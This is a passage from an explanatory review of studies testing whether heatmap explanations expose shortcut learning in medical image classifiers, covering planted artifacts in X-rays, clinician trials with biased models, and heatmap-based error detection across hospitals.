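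Two dermatologists then independently reviewed thousands of images without knowing which version was which. For each pair, they noted which image looked more like a melanoma and described every difference in their own words.

The most frequent difference was darker pigment in the lesion, a medically sound cue. It appeared in most pairs, nearly always in the malignant version. The exception was ModelDerm on dermoscopic images, which it had never been trained on. Some classifiers also responded to irregular pigment networks, the number of colours or a blue-white veil, all of which dermatologists use.

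Other differences were in the surrounding skin. Hair was usually associated with a benign prediction in dermoscopic images, while brown spots made some classifiers more likely to predict benign and others malignant. A pinker background affected the predictions of most classifiers. The pink was often an even tint over the whole image, which suggests it came from lighting or camera settings.

The team confirmed the last finding by shifting the colour of all 20,260 dermoscopic images and recording the scores. Making the images pinker moved DeepDerm's scores towards benign, by up to 0.17, and Scanoma's towards malignant, as the generated pairs had indicated. In ordinary photographs, darker background skin was associated with malignant predictions. The team could not run a similar test for this, and could not tell from the pairs whether the darker skin reflected poor lighting or the patient's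 skin colour.

The number of pairs in which a feature differs also doesn't measure the feature's effect on diagnoses, because it depends on how common the feature is, how readily the generator alters it and how easily a dermatologist notices the change. DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge that the audit provides little information about rare features, such as patches. A classifier could pass the audit and still call a melanoma benign because of a patch beside it.

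## Experiments that plant an artifact and ask whether heatmaps reveal it

Published cases can't show how often heatmaps reveal a shortcut, because developers who miss a shortcut don't know there is anything to report. If ten networks rely on a hospital marker and the developers of three notice it from heatmaps, those three may write papers about it, and the literature will contain three successes and no failures. Published cases also provide little evidence about false alarms, since few people write up a highlighted marker that turned out not to affect the network's predictions.

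Researchers can estimate both rates if they themselves put the artifact into the training images. They can then confirm that one network depends on the artifact and another doesn't, and compare the two networks' heatmaps.

### A hospital tag on hand X-rays

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether heatmaps reveal artifacts planted in X-rays of children's hands, which doctors use to judge how mature the bones are. They trained networks on 12,282 images to sort hands into five stages, from infancy to after puberty. For one set of networks, they added a tag with the letters MGH to images of the pre-puberty stage. For others, they added a pair of vertical stripes or blurred the background. They repeated the experiment with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

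To check that a network relied on the artifact, the researchers added it to images that the network had not classified as pre-puberty. The network counted as reliant if more than 85% of these images changed to pre-puberty, and as clean if fewer than 10% changed class for any of the three artifacts. This is an edit test on a whole collection of images, so they knew whether the network relied on the artifact before they made any heatmaps.

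They compared four heatmap methods: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over 50 noisy copies of the image), integrated gradients (like expected gradients, but with a single black reference image) and guided backpropagation. They measured the similarity of two heatmaps with the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images. As a rule of thumb, they considered 0.2 to 0.4 weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 strong. The main results for hands follow, where the "ideal map" is bright only over the artifact.

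| Heatmaps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tag-reliant network on tagged images, and the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Clean network on tagged images, and the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Tag-reliant and clean networks, on images without the tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Blur-reliant network on blurred images, and the ideal map | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

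The first row is fairly encouraging because all four methods highlighted the tag when the network relied on it and the image contained it. They largely failed on the blurred background, even though the researchers knew exactly where the blur was.

### Artifacts that nobody suspects

The first row describes a known artifact, which the auditor already suspects. The auditor can choose images that contain the tag, compute the heatmap for the stage that the tag predicts, and check whether the heatmap highlights the tag. When the artifact is unknown, the auditor has no reason to choose those images or that stage.

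Adebayo and colleagues simulated this case with images that had no tag. A heatmap can't highlight a tag that isn't there, so the only possible sign of reliance is a difference between the reliant network's heatmaps and a clean network's. The researchers conclude that the methods gave no such sign. But three of the methods had similarity scores of 0.35 to 0.39, which count as weak similarity by the researchers' own rule, so those heatmaps did differ. Heatmaps from two clean networks trained from different random starting weights might differ as much, though. In practice, an auditor also has only one network and no clean one to compare it with.

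This simulation is too pessimistic for common artifacts. If every image of one stage has a tag, anyone who browses a few dozen heatmaps will come across it. The simulation is closer to the case of a rare artifact, or one from a ward the auditor didn't sample.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objected to the measures themselves. On simple drawings of hearts and ovals, they found that heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 against the ideal map, where a perfect heatmap scores 1. (Adebayo and colleagues had measured a likeness close to zero between random images, so the scale evidently depends a lot on the kind of picture.)

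As an alternative, they asked whether a second program could tell from a heatmap if the network that produced it relied on the artifact. For each artifact they trained 100 reliant and 100 clean networks, then trained the program on heatmaps from 70 of each and tested it on heatmaps from the rest. Guessing would be right half the time. On one set of drawings the program was right 80% of the time for a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise spread over the whole image. On pictures of three-dimensional shapes it was right at least 98% of the time, even for images without the artifact and from classes unconnected with it. People could see nothing unusual in those heatmaps.

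So heatmaps can contain information about a shortcut that no person would notice. It isn't clear how an auditor could use this, because anyone assembling the program's training set would already have to know what the artifact is. The program learned from 140 networks whose status was known, half of them trained with the artifact it was meant to detect.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested two other kinds of explanation. TCAV measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that the user defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, missed the blur, and gave no false positives on clean networks. The second kind lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. This helped only if the auditor started from an image with the artifact. An automatic search for concepts, which first cuts the image into segments, isolated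 the tag in only 25% of examples.

### Two hundred people and a dog classifier

The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, how likely they were to recommend a network for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The network classified dog breeds, not X-rays. The researchers told only some participants that it might rely on artifacts. These are the median ratings of the network that did rely on them.

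| What participants saw | No warning | Warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |

The heatmaps lowered people's confidence in the faulty network from 4 to 3, the midpoint of the scale, while people who saw heatmaps of a clean network still gave it a 4. The warning didn't change the rating of 3, and only participants with both a warning and concept scores rejected the network. A heatmap can therefore resemble the ideal map quite closely without persuading people that the network is faulty.

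*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found something similar. They trained a network on birds pasted onto skies and dogs pasted onto bamboo forests. The heatmaps matched the looser of two reference maps of the background, with scores between 0.78 and 0.98. Yet users did not convincingly reject this network, though they did reject networks with other faults.

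### Bright marks on clean networks

The second row of the first table is more worrying for anyone who has found a marker highlighted in a heatmap. When a clean network processed a tagged image, its heatmap matched the ideal map of the tag only somewhat less closely than the reliant network's did. For the dog photographs, the plain gradient scored higher for the clean network (0.76) than for the reliant one (0.71).

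Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, used 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They trained some networks with a translucent watermark on 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs, some with it on half of each, and some without it. The first group had learned a shortcut, since their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in photographs of both animals.

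The researchers then applied five heatmap methods to each test image with and without the watermark, and measured how bright the watermarked area was relative to the whole map. The presence of the watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in this measure, while whether the network had learned to associate it with dogs explained at most 3%. The heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that finds sharp boundaries without using the network. The watermark also got much less weight when the files stored bright areas as low numbers instead of high ones. X-ray machines can differ in the same way, as they did between Mount Sinai's two departments.

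Some of the heatmaps that highlight the watermark may be accurate in a narrow sense, because the watermark did affect the networks' scores. Networks trained without watermarks ranked the animals slightly worse when half the test images had one (0.87 instead of 0.90). But this drop came from the watermark being unfamiliar, not from a learned shortcut, so an auditor who removed watermarks from the training data would be fixing the wrong problem.

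One of the five methods was layer-wise relevance propagation, with the settings Lapuschkin and his colleagues had used to find the source tag on horse pictures. The heatmap alone would not have been enough to show that the classifier relied on the tag, but their conclusion still stands because pasting the tag onto a picture of a car made the classifier label it a horse.

### Tags, lines and a covered corner in chest X-rays

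Most of the methods in these tests were variants of the gradient. Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, compared a wider range of methods on chest X-rays from CheXpert, using networks trained to detect an enlarged heart. They planted a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines, or a slanting dark area across the bottom of the image. The artifact appeared on 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100% of the training images with the disease and on none of the images without it. The test images had the same proportions, so the AUC rose as more images contained the artifact, and was almost 1 at 100%.

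Their main measure, confounder sensitivity, is the share of the artifact's pixels that are among the brightest 10% of the heatmap. If a tag covers 400 pixels and 320 of them are that bright, the score is 0.8. A random heatmap would score about 0.1. They also checked whether the heatmap changed when they added or removed the artifact. They used only images in which the artifact changed the network's answer.

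SHAP came out best among the methods that work on an ordinary network. It hides patches of the image in many combinations and divides the resulting changes in the score among the patches. It was extremely good at finding the tag but struggled with the vertical lines, probably because a tag fits inside one or two patches and a line does not. The gradient-based methods, guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM, did poorly. Guided backpropagation gave the artifact about the same score whether or not the training images had contained it. (That isn't quite proof of a false alarm, since even the clean network's answer had changed on the images they used.)

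Attri-Net had the best overall balance. It is a classifier rather than a heatmap method for existing networks, and it generates a map for each disease, then bases its diagnosis on that map. Only its maps made the vertical lines recognisable to a person. A later paper, *Attri-Net* (2024), planted the text "CXR-ROOM1" on X-rays with enlarged hearts, and the text was legible in a single picture that summarises the features the classifier uses to detect that disease. This is the most promising result here for finding unknown artifacts, because nobody had to pick the right patient first, but it doesn't help a hospital that has bought a different classifier.

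Both of Sun and colleagues' measures count the artifact's pixels, so they apply only to artifacts whose location is known. Their recommendation of SHAP therefore doesn't contradict Adebayo and colleagues' doubts about unknown artifacts.

### Training a network to use the right region

*Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) tested in two tasks whether training a network until its heatmap covers the right region improves its results on new data. Such training should help if a heatmap over the wrong region is a reliable sign of a shortcut.

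In the training set for enlarged hearts, 90% of the X-rays with the disease came from PadChest and most of the healthy ones came from the NIH. In the training set for pneumonia, the disease was linked to the AP or PA projection in the same way. The test images had the opposite pattern, so a network that relied on the hospital or the projection would do badly.

The researchers tried several ways to make networks ignore everything outside a mask. For heart images, the mask was a circle that left out the edges of the image, and for pneumonia images, it was a set of boxes around the affected areas.

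- Masked training scrambles the pixels outside the mask in every training image.
- ActDiff shows the network both the scrambled and the intact image, and penalises any difference between its internal features for the two.
- Adversarial training has the same aim, but uses a second network that tries to tell the two sets of features apart.
- GradMask and an older method, Right for the Right Reasons, penalise the gradient outside the mask, and so act on the heatmap directly.

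The overlap in the table is the area shared by the mask and the brightest part of the gradient heatmap, divided by the area either covers.

| Training | Enlarged heart: AUC | Overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
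| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Right for the Right Reasons | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

In the heart task, the network with the best AUC had a slightly worse heatmap than the ordinarily trained network. In the pneumonia task, the network with the best heatmap did no better than guessing, and the one with the best AUC had a lower overlap than the ordinarily trained network. With balanced data, ordinary training reached AUCs of 0.93 in the heart task and 0.76 in the pneumonia task, so even the best method recovered less than a third of the lost AUC in the heart task.

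A good heatmap and good performance may not go together, for several reasons. The shortcut may lie inside the mask, as scanner grain and contrast do, and the AP projection enlarges the heart itself. None of these methods discourages a network from using such cues. A convolutional network also applies the same filters everywhere, so a filter it learned from the lungs may respond to a shoulder and brighten it on the heatmap, even if the diagnosis rests mainly on the lungs. The boxes are also a strict standard. Averaged over many images, ActDiff's heatmaps had moved towards the lungs, which is sensible, but if a network compares the diseased lung with the healthy one, highlighting the healthy one doesn't improve its score.

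Viviano and colleagues caution that they used small datasets and extreme shifts. In a third, artificial task, the network had to count crosses, and the shortcut was a small box in a corner. In that task, better heatmaps did accompany better performance.

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) give a similar answer for a wider set of planted shortcuts. They put small pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and correlated the type of clothing with a coloured patch, the background or a tint over the whole image. Penalties on the heatmap raised the share of its brightness on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Adding training images that showed only the clothing raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. The added images helped most with patches and strongly correlated backgrounds, and less with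 the tint, which also covers the clothing.

### Ranking regions across a whole dataset

OSCAR, the method that Achara and colleagues published in December 2025, tests whether a classifier relies on the regions that reveal some other attribute, such as the patient's sex. It does not require anyone to recognise an artifact in a heatmap.

1. The auditor takes the classifier under test and trains two more networks. A baseline network learns the same diagnosis from data in which the attribute and the disease are unrelated, and an attribute network learns to predict the attribute.
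2. Software computes a heatmap for each test image with each of the three networks.
3. It divides the images into regions and ranks these by their average brightness, with 1 for the brightest.
4. It takes each region's median rank over all test images, which gives one ranking per network.
5. It calculates how far the tested classifier and the attribute network agree beyond what the baseline explains.
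6. It maps the regions that contribute most to this agreement.

The fifth step computes a partial correlation. The software fits a straight line that predicts the tested classifier's ranks from the baseline's, and keeps the errors. It does the same for the attribute network's ranks, then correlates the two sets of errors. Here is an invented example for fluid around the lungs, with sex as the attribute.

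| Region | Baseline rank | Tested rank | Sex rank | Tested error | Sex error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lung base | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Breast shadow | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1.2 | −1.5 |
| Upper lung | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Corner | 4 | 3 | 2 | −0.4 | −0.5 |

The errors are proportional, so the partial correlation is 1. Wherever the tested classifier differs from the baseline, it moves towards the regions that reveal sex.

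Achara and colleagues trained a classifier on 10,000 chest X-rays from CheXpert in which, with 50 exceptions, the patients with fluid were women and those without it were men. The partial correlation was 0.90 to 0.92 for one type of network and 0.76 to 0.80 for another. For Alzheimer's disease in brain scans it was 0.89. As they added exceptions to the chest X-rays, the correlation fell towards zero, as it should. The biased classifier and the balanced baseline both encoded sex, but only the biased one depended on it much. A simpler check failed to show this difference, because sex could be predicted from the internal features with an AUC of 0.92 for the biased classifier and 0.91 for the baseline.

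The statistical test for these figures probably overstates their certainty. It shuffles regions as if they were independent, but neighbouring regions get similar values, partly because the software enlarges a coarse Grad-CAM grid.

OSCAR requires the suspected attribute to be named in advance and recorded for every image, but not its location. It can therefore test for a shortcut such as sex, which doctors can't point to on a scan, but not for a marker that nobody has thought of. An auditor with those records can also compare the classifier's accuracy in each group. On balanced test images, the biased classifier was right for only 26% of the patients in its worst group, which is enough warning without a heatmap. OSCAR adds the location of the suspicious regions, and the researchers used this to reduce the influence of those regions in the trained network. In a test on photographs of faces,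 this raised accuracy in the worst group from 21% to 75%. For chest X-rays, it rose only from 26% to 30% with one network and fell slightly with the other, presumably because the signs of sex are spread over much of the image.

*ICON decomposition* (2026) also needs a list of the concepts to check. Its developers tested it by planting timestamps and microscope artifacts in skin images at varying strengths. Clustering heatmaps, as Lapuschkin and Anders did, doesn't require a list of concepts. Neither does a method in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025), which summarises heatmaps by the image segments they highlight. On everyday photographs, it found planted shortcuts that changed position, appeared in only a small fraction of images and barely affected accuracy.

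### Whether visible marks are the easy case

A defender of heatmaps could reply that these negative results come mostly from blurs, tints and differences between hospitals, which have no specific location in the image, whereas the famous cases involve letters and rulers. The experiments support part of this argument. Heatmaps matched the tag far better than the blur, SHAP found the tag more easily than the lines, and heatmaps and performance agreed when the shortcut was a box in a corner.

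But these results show only how often a heatmap highlights an artifact that the network uses. Clark and colleagues' watermark was visible and stayed in one place, and the heatmaps highlighted it whether or not the network had learned from it. Metal letters, rulers and printed text have the same sharp edges as the watermark. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 30% chance that a network relies on its marker, and that the heatmap would highlight the marker in 90% of reliant networks and 80% of clean ones. A highlighted marker then raises the probability only to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.56), or 33%. Swapping the marker and measuring the score would be a far better test of whether the network relies on it, though the heatmap can still suggest what to swap.

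Diffuse artifacts aren't unusual either. For instance, Dack and Dai's networks still identified the source of an X-ray almost perfectly when the image had no corner markers.

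## Whether heatmaps warn doctors and hospitals of a faulty model

In the experiments with planted artifacts, researchers could compare a faulty network with a clean one and examine as many heatmaps as they liked. A doctor usually sees one heatmap beside one prediction and has to decide whether to trust that prediction for the patient. Some regulators have hoped that this is enough for doctors to catch a model's mistakes. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. Presumably, a doctor who saw that a pneumonia heatmap highlighted the shoulder would then disregard the prediction.

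### Clinicians shown a model with a built-in bias

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested whether heatmaps warn clinicians of a faulty model. They ran a randomized survey of 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read short case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a lasting narrowing of the airways) was to be the cause.

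Clinicians assessed the first two vignettes without AI, as a baseline. The next six included a model's score from 0 to 100 for each of three diagnoses. A standard model produced all the scores in three of these vignettes, and a biased model produced one of the three scores in the other three. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps as well as the scores and 231 to see only the scores.

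trials.co's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, a copy of the study's entry in the trial register, describes three biased models, of which each clinician saw one:

- The pneumonia model gave a high score to every patient aged 80 or over.
- The heart failure model gave a high score to every patient with a body mass index of 30 or more.
- The COPD model gave a high score whenever the researchers had applied a particular filter to the X-ray.

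The filter comes closest to the hospital and scanner differences in the earlier cases, because it changes the image and not the patient.

Grad-CAM heatmaps appeared for any diagnosis with a score above 50. The team made the fault in the biased pneumonia model easy to see by using a network trained to predict age. The example heatmap that the University of Michigan published highlights the bones, not the lungs. Sarah Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected participants to notice such maps and stop relying on the predictions.

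| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from baseline (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Standard model, scores only | 75.9% | +2.9 points (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model, with heatmaps | 77.4% | +4.4 points (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model, scores only | 61.7% | −11.3 points (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model, with heatmaps | 63.9% | −9.1 points (−13.2 to −4.9) |

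With the biased models, clinicians who saw heatmaps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who did not (this does not exactly match the table because of rounding). With the standard model, the difference was 1.5 points. Heatmaps may therefore help slightly in general, but there is little evidence that clinicians used them to tell good predictions from bad ones. With the biased models, clinicians mainly lost specificity by accepting diagnoses that the patients did not have, as one would expect when models give high scores too often.

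Jabbour and colleagues conclude that heatmaps did not mitigate the harm. The confidence interval for the 2.3 points runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so heatmaps may have made up for nearly two thirds of the 11.3-point loss, but the data rule out that they made up for all of it.

### From a survey to a ward

Participants were randomly assigned to see heatmaps or not, so the comparison between the two groups is sound. The comparison with the baseline is a little weaker because the vignettes without AI always came first, and practice or fatigue could have changed the later answers. But accuracy rose with the standard model in the same part of the survey, so fatigue can't be the main reason for the 11-point drop.

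It is harder to know whether the result would hold in a hospital. The participants filled in a web form with no patient at stake. They were also young (median age 34), and they treat patients rather than read X-rays all day. Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% of them didn't know that models could be systematically biased. Telling them might have helped, although in Adebayo and colleagues' experiment with dog photographs, a warning did not change how people who saw heatmaps rated the faulty network.

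Radiologists might interpret the maps better, but they too follow bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the share fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

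The *Augmentation or erosion?* review cautions that these figures don't apply directly to clinical practice, because the system was simulated and 12 of its last 40 suggestions were wrong.

Each participant in the Michigan study encountered the biased model only three times. A doctor who used the same product for months might notice that it flags pneumonia in everyone over 80, and a hospital that looked through several hundred heatmaps before buying the product might notice the bright bones, but the survey tested neither possibility. However, a real shortcut is likely to be less obvious than one that researchers designed to be noticed.

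### Other studies of readers

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) ran a radiography trial with a network that was unintentionally faulty. For *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, they trained it on MURA, the Stanford collection of limb X-rays, and ran it on 21 examinations from an Australian hospital. It was right on 12 of them. Nine of the 21 showed an abnormality, so calling every examination normal would have been equally accurate. They then showed the network's heatmaps and diagnoses to 40 radiographers and 54 students, three examinations each. The feedback improved accuracy overall, but not when the network was wrong, and students did not benefit on the abnormal cases. Participants trusted the network less at the end than at the beginning. The feedback may therefore have warned them to some extent, but they saw both heatmaps and diagnoses, so the loss of trust can't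 be attributed to the heatmaps.

In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) showed 33 physicians and medical students eight kinds of explanation, with one correct and one wrong AI diagnosis for each. Overall, participants trusted half of the wrong diagnoses. Heatmaps led to the most false diagnoses, and participants found them harder to understand than a diagnosis with no explanation (2.73 against 3.24 on a five-point scale). But each kind of explanation had only one wrong diagnosis, so one difficult X-ray could make a method look bad. This makes the ranking of the methods weak evidence, though the overall rate of misplaced trust is somewhat stronger.

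Two studies report more favourable results. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, a study of genetic syndromes visible in the face, a wrong AI answer lowered users' confidence by 0.154 when they saw a heatmap and by 0.056 when they did not. This is the desired effect, but the standard errors were large. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports that three radiologists' accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% once they saw Grad-CAM maps. They had already read the same 912 images without the maps, so the second look may account for part of the gain. The network was also nearly always right, so the rise in accuracy is weak evidence that readers would catch a faulty one.

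Few studies have tested whether heatmaps warn doctors and hospitals of a faulty model. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians judged explanations, with a median of 10 clinicians per study. Of the 33 that measured trust with a dedicated instrument, 24 found that explanations increased it. Only six explicitly tested whether explanations keep clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Two of these found a benefit, both with explanations designed for that purpose, and two found harm. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians accepted 86% of the predictions on cases the researchers had chosen because the model was wrong.

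Two of the better studies in the review suggest that heatmaps often change little. Thirty-five neurosurgeons diagnosed brain scans with 82.5% accuracy unaided, 87.7% with a network's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and SmoothGrad maps. The gain from adding the maps was not statistically significant. In an emergency department that used a network with Grad-CAM on live patients, 45 physicians did not change their diagnoses.

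### Where the heatmap peaks and where radiologists point

A heatmap can warn a doctor only if its bright areas normally coincide with the disease. In 2022 a team led by Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and Adriel Saporta tested this with CheXlocalize, a set of Stanford chest X-rays on which radiologists had outlined the abnormalities. The team compared seven heatmap methods with human experts on 10 conditions, according to Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*. Ridley writes in *Solving the 'black box'* that all seven did consistently worse than the radiologists, and the team judged the maps not yet reliable enough to validate individual decisions.

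Chapagai and colleagues used the same benchmark in November 2026 as part of a much larger study. They trained two networks on NIH images, a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer (a newer design that cuts the image into patches and relates every patch to every other). Across 520 findings in the benchmark, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map lay inside the outline for 57.5% with DenseNet-121 and 38.1% with the transformer. Radiologists who marked the most representative point placed it inside the outline 88.8% of the time.

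Some misses occurred because the network had not detected the finding. DenseNet-121 hit 54.1% of all 827 outlined findings at Stanford, but 68.7% of those it had classified as present. Larger findings are also easier to hit. At the NIH, the peak fell inside the marked box for 96.4% of enlarged hearts, while in X-rays from Hanoi it did so for only 5.3% of cases of pleural thickening, a change along the thin lining of the lung. A doctor who distrusted every prediction with a misplaced peak would therefore reject many correct ones.

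### Can a program use the heatmap to catch errors?

Chapagai and colleagues then asked whether heatmaps help identify individual wrong predictions at a new hospital. They ran both networks on 21,834 X-rays from the NIH, 720 from Stanford and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made a separate decision about each finding in each X-ray, with 12 findings for the NIH and Hanoi images and eight for Stanford's, which gave 303,768 decisions per network.

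To turn a heatmap into a number, they calculated its anatomical enrichment:

E = (share of the heatmap's brightness inside the chest) / (share of the image that the chest covers)

If the chest covers 60% of an X-ray and contains 90% of the heatmap's brightness, E is 0.90/0.60 = 1.5. A heatmap spread evenly over the image has an E of 1, and one that is bright mainly in the corners has an E below 1. Dividing by the chest's share of the image corrects for differences in how hospitals frame the chest. In a tightly cropped X-ray where the chest covers 90% of the image, even a uniform heatmap has 90% of its brightness there.

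If sensible heatmaps accompany correct predictions, E should be higher when the network is right to flag a finding as present than when it is wrong. The researchers measured this with an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct flag has a higher E than a randomly chosen wrong one. For comparison, they did the same with the margin, the distance between the network's score and its threshold.

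| Network and test images | Flags that were wrong | AUC of enrichment | AUC of margin | Change from adding enrichment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DenseNet-121, NIH | 64% | 0.484 | 0.646 | +0.002 |
| DenseNet-121, Stanford | 47% | 0.487 | 0.607 | −0.009 |
| DenseNet-121, Hanoi | 57% | 0.618 | 0.685 | −0.023 |
| Transformer, NIH | 65% | 0.524 | 0.660 | 0.000 |
| Transformer, Stanford | 49% | 0.536 | 0.656 | +0.005 |
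| Transformer, Hanoi | 63% | 0.522 | 0.681 | +0.002 |

The last column compares two error detectors that the researchers fitted on half of the NIH test patients. The larger one estimates the chance that a flag is correct as

σ(γ₀ + γ₁m + γ₂g + γ₃E)

where m is the margin, g is how much the score changes when the X-ray is mirrored, and σ converts the sum into a probability. The smaller one leaves out E. Allowing for statistical uncertainty, the data exclude a gain above 0.011 from adding enrichment, for either network at any site.

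Adding enrichment made the NIH detector worse for DenseNet-121 in Hanoi. At the NIH, flags with more concentrated heatmaps were slightly more often wrong after accounting for m and g (γ₃ = −0.071), and an increase of one standard deviation in E multiplied the odds of a correct flag by 0.93. When the researchers fitted the detector on the Hanoi images instead, γ₃ was +0.348 and the same increase multiplied the odds by 1.42. A hospital in Hanoi that adopted the NIH detector would have placed less trust in flags with concentrated heatmaps, although these were slightly more likely to be correct there. Enrichment did not significantly improve the detector fitted in Hanoi either.

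Much of the reversal probably comes from the mix of findings. It does not mean that the network read X-rays in an opposite way in Vietnam. In Hanoi, DenseNet-121 flagged infiltration 195 times, but only 58 X-rays had that label, so at least 137 of those flags were wrong. Infiltration heatmaps are also rather diffuse (a median E of 1.33, against 1.94 for an enlarged heart). Together, these two facts are enough to make a low E look like a sign of error, but a doctor can't use it to decide which infiltration flags to disbelieve. Within single findings, the median AUC of enrichment was 0.51 at the NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi, close to guessing. The labels may also contribute, because a program extracted the NIH labels from written reports, and some of the flags counted as wrong there are probably right.

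The margin was not a very good error detector either, but it was useful. When the researchers kept only the half of DenseNet-121's Hanoi flags with the largest margins, the share of wrong flags fell from 56.6% to 42.1%. Keeping the half with the highest enrichment lowered the share to 50.3% in Hanoi but raised it slightly at the NIH, from 63.6% to 64.8%.

Enrichment worked better for missed findings, as long as the researchers refitted the detector with labels from the new hospital. At Stanford, the AUC for recognising a miss then rose by 0.030 for DenseNet-121 and 0.052 for the transformer. Chapagai and colleagues think that a hospital with such labels should first use them to adjust its thresholds.

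### Why a wrong flag can have a sensible heatmap

Part of the explanation for DenseNet-121 is that its class activation map only divides its score among regions of the image, as in the earlier 2 by 2 example, so a higher score always comes with a larger total on the map. If the haze in that example came from an old scar instead of pneumonia, the diagnosis would be wrong, but every number in the table would be the same.

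The only thing the heatmap adds to the score is the location of the evidence. Enrichment measures that location, so the arithmetic doesn't rule out that it could be useful. But a false alarm usually arises because something in the chest resembles the disease, so the heatmap is bright there, as it would be for a real case. DenseNet-121's median enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, for both correct and wrong flags.

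The transformer's heatmaps are not a rearrangement of its score, and Grad-CAM works poorly on it, so the researchers also used SHAP and LIME. LIME hides segments of the image in random combinations and fits a weighted sum to the resulting scores. Enrichment calculated from these maps did not identify the transformer's errors either. Chapagai and colleagues tested only one summary of the heatmaps, and they did not ask any radiologists to read them. Other summaries may do better. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* reports that the entropy of Grad-CAM maps, a measure of how spread out they are, distinguished correct from wrong predictions in images of blood cells.

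### One map at a time, or many together

An error detector relies on differences between correct and wrong predictions, and an artifact that affects both may produce none. Suppose a network's heatmaps highlight a metal letter in each of 1,000 X-rays, whether or not the diagnosis is right. The heatmaps would have an AUC of 0.5 for detecting errors, but a researcher who looked at 20 of them would see the letter in each and could then swap it. Chapagai and colleagues did not test whether people can find artifacts this way.

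Their networks may not have been good subjects for such a test. Fewer than 3% of DenseNet-121's flags had an enrichment below 1, so it seldom relied mainly on the corners and edges. Most of its errors probably had other causes, some of which, such as contrast or scanner grain, leave the heatmap inside the chest. The study provides strong evidence against using this measure to check individual patients, but much less evidence about whether heatmaps can expose a network that depends on a marker.

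A reader who looks through many heatmaps will also find suspicious ones among correct predictions. In *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians reviewed 100 heatmaps from chest X-rays that the network had classified correctly, and saw attention to artifacts in 9% of them. Without a similar count for wrong predictions, a reader cannot tell whether 9% is a cause for concern.

Hospitals could also use software to monitor heatmaps in bulk. For DenseNet-121, enrichment was significantly lower at Stanford than at the NIH for five of the six findings with enough flags; for enlarged hearts, it fell from 1.94 to 1.71. Software could detect such a shift without diagnoses to compare against, but the hospital could not tell from the shift alone what it meant. The transformer's enrichment rose at Stanford when all findings were pooled, yet at its thresholds the model missed nearly all the edema there, as DenseNet-121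 did.

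## What a test at another hospital catches and what it misses

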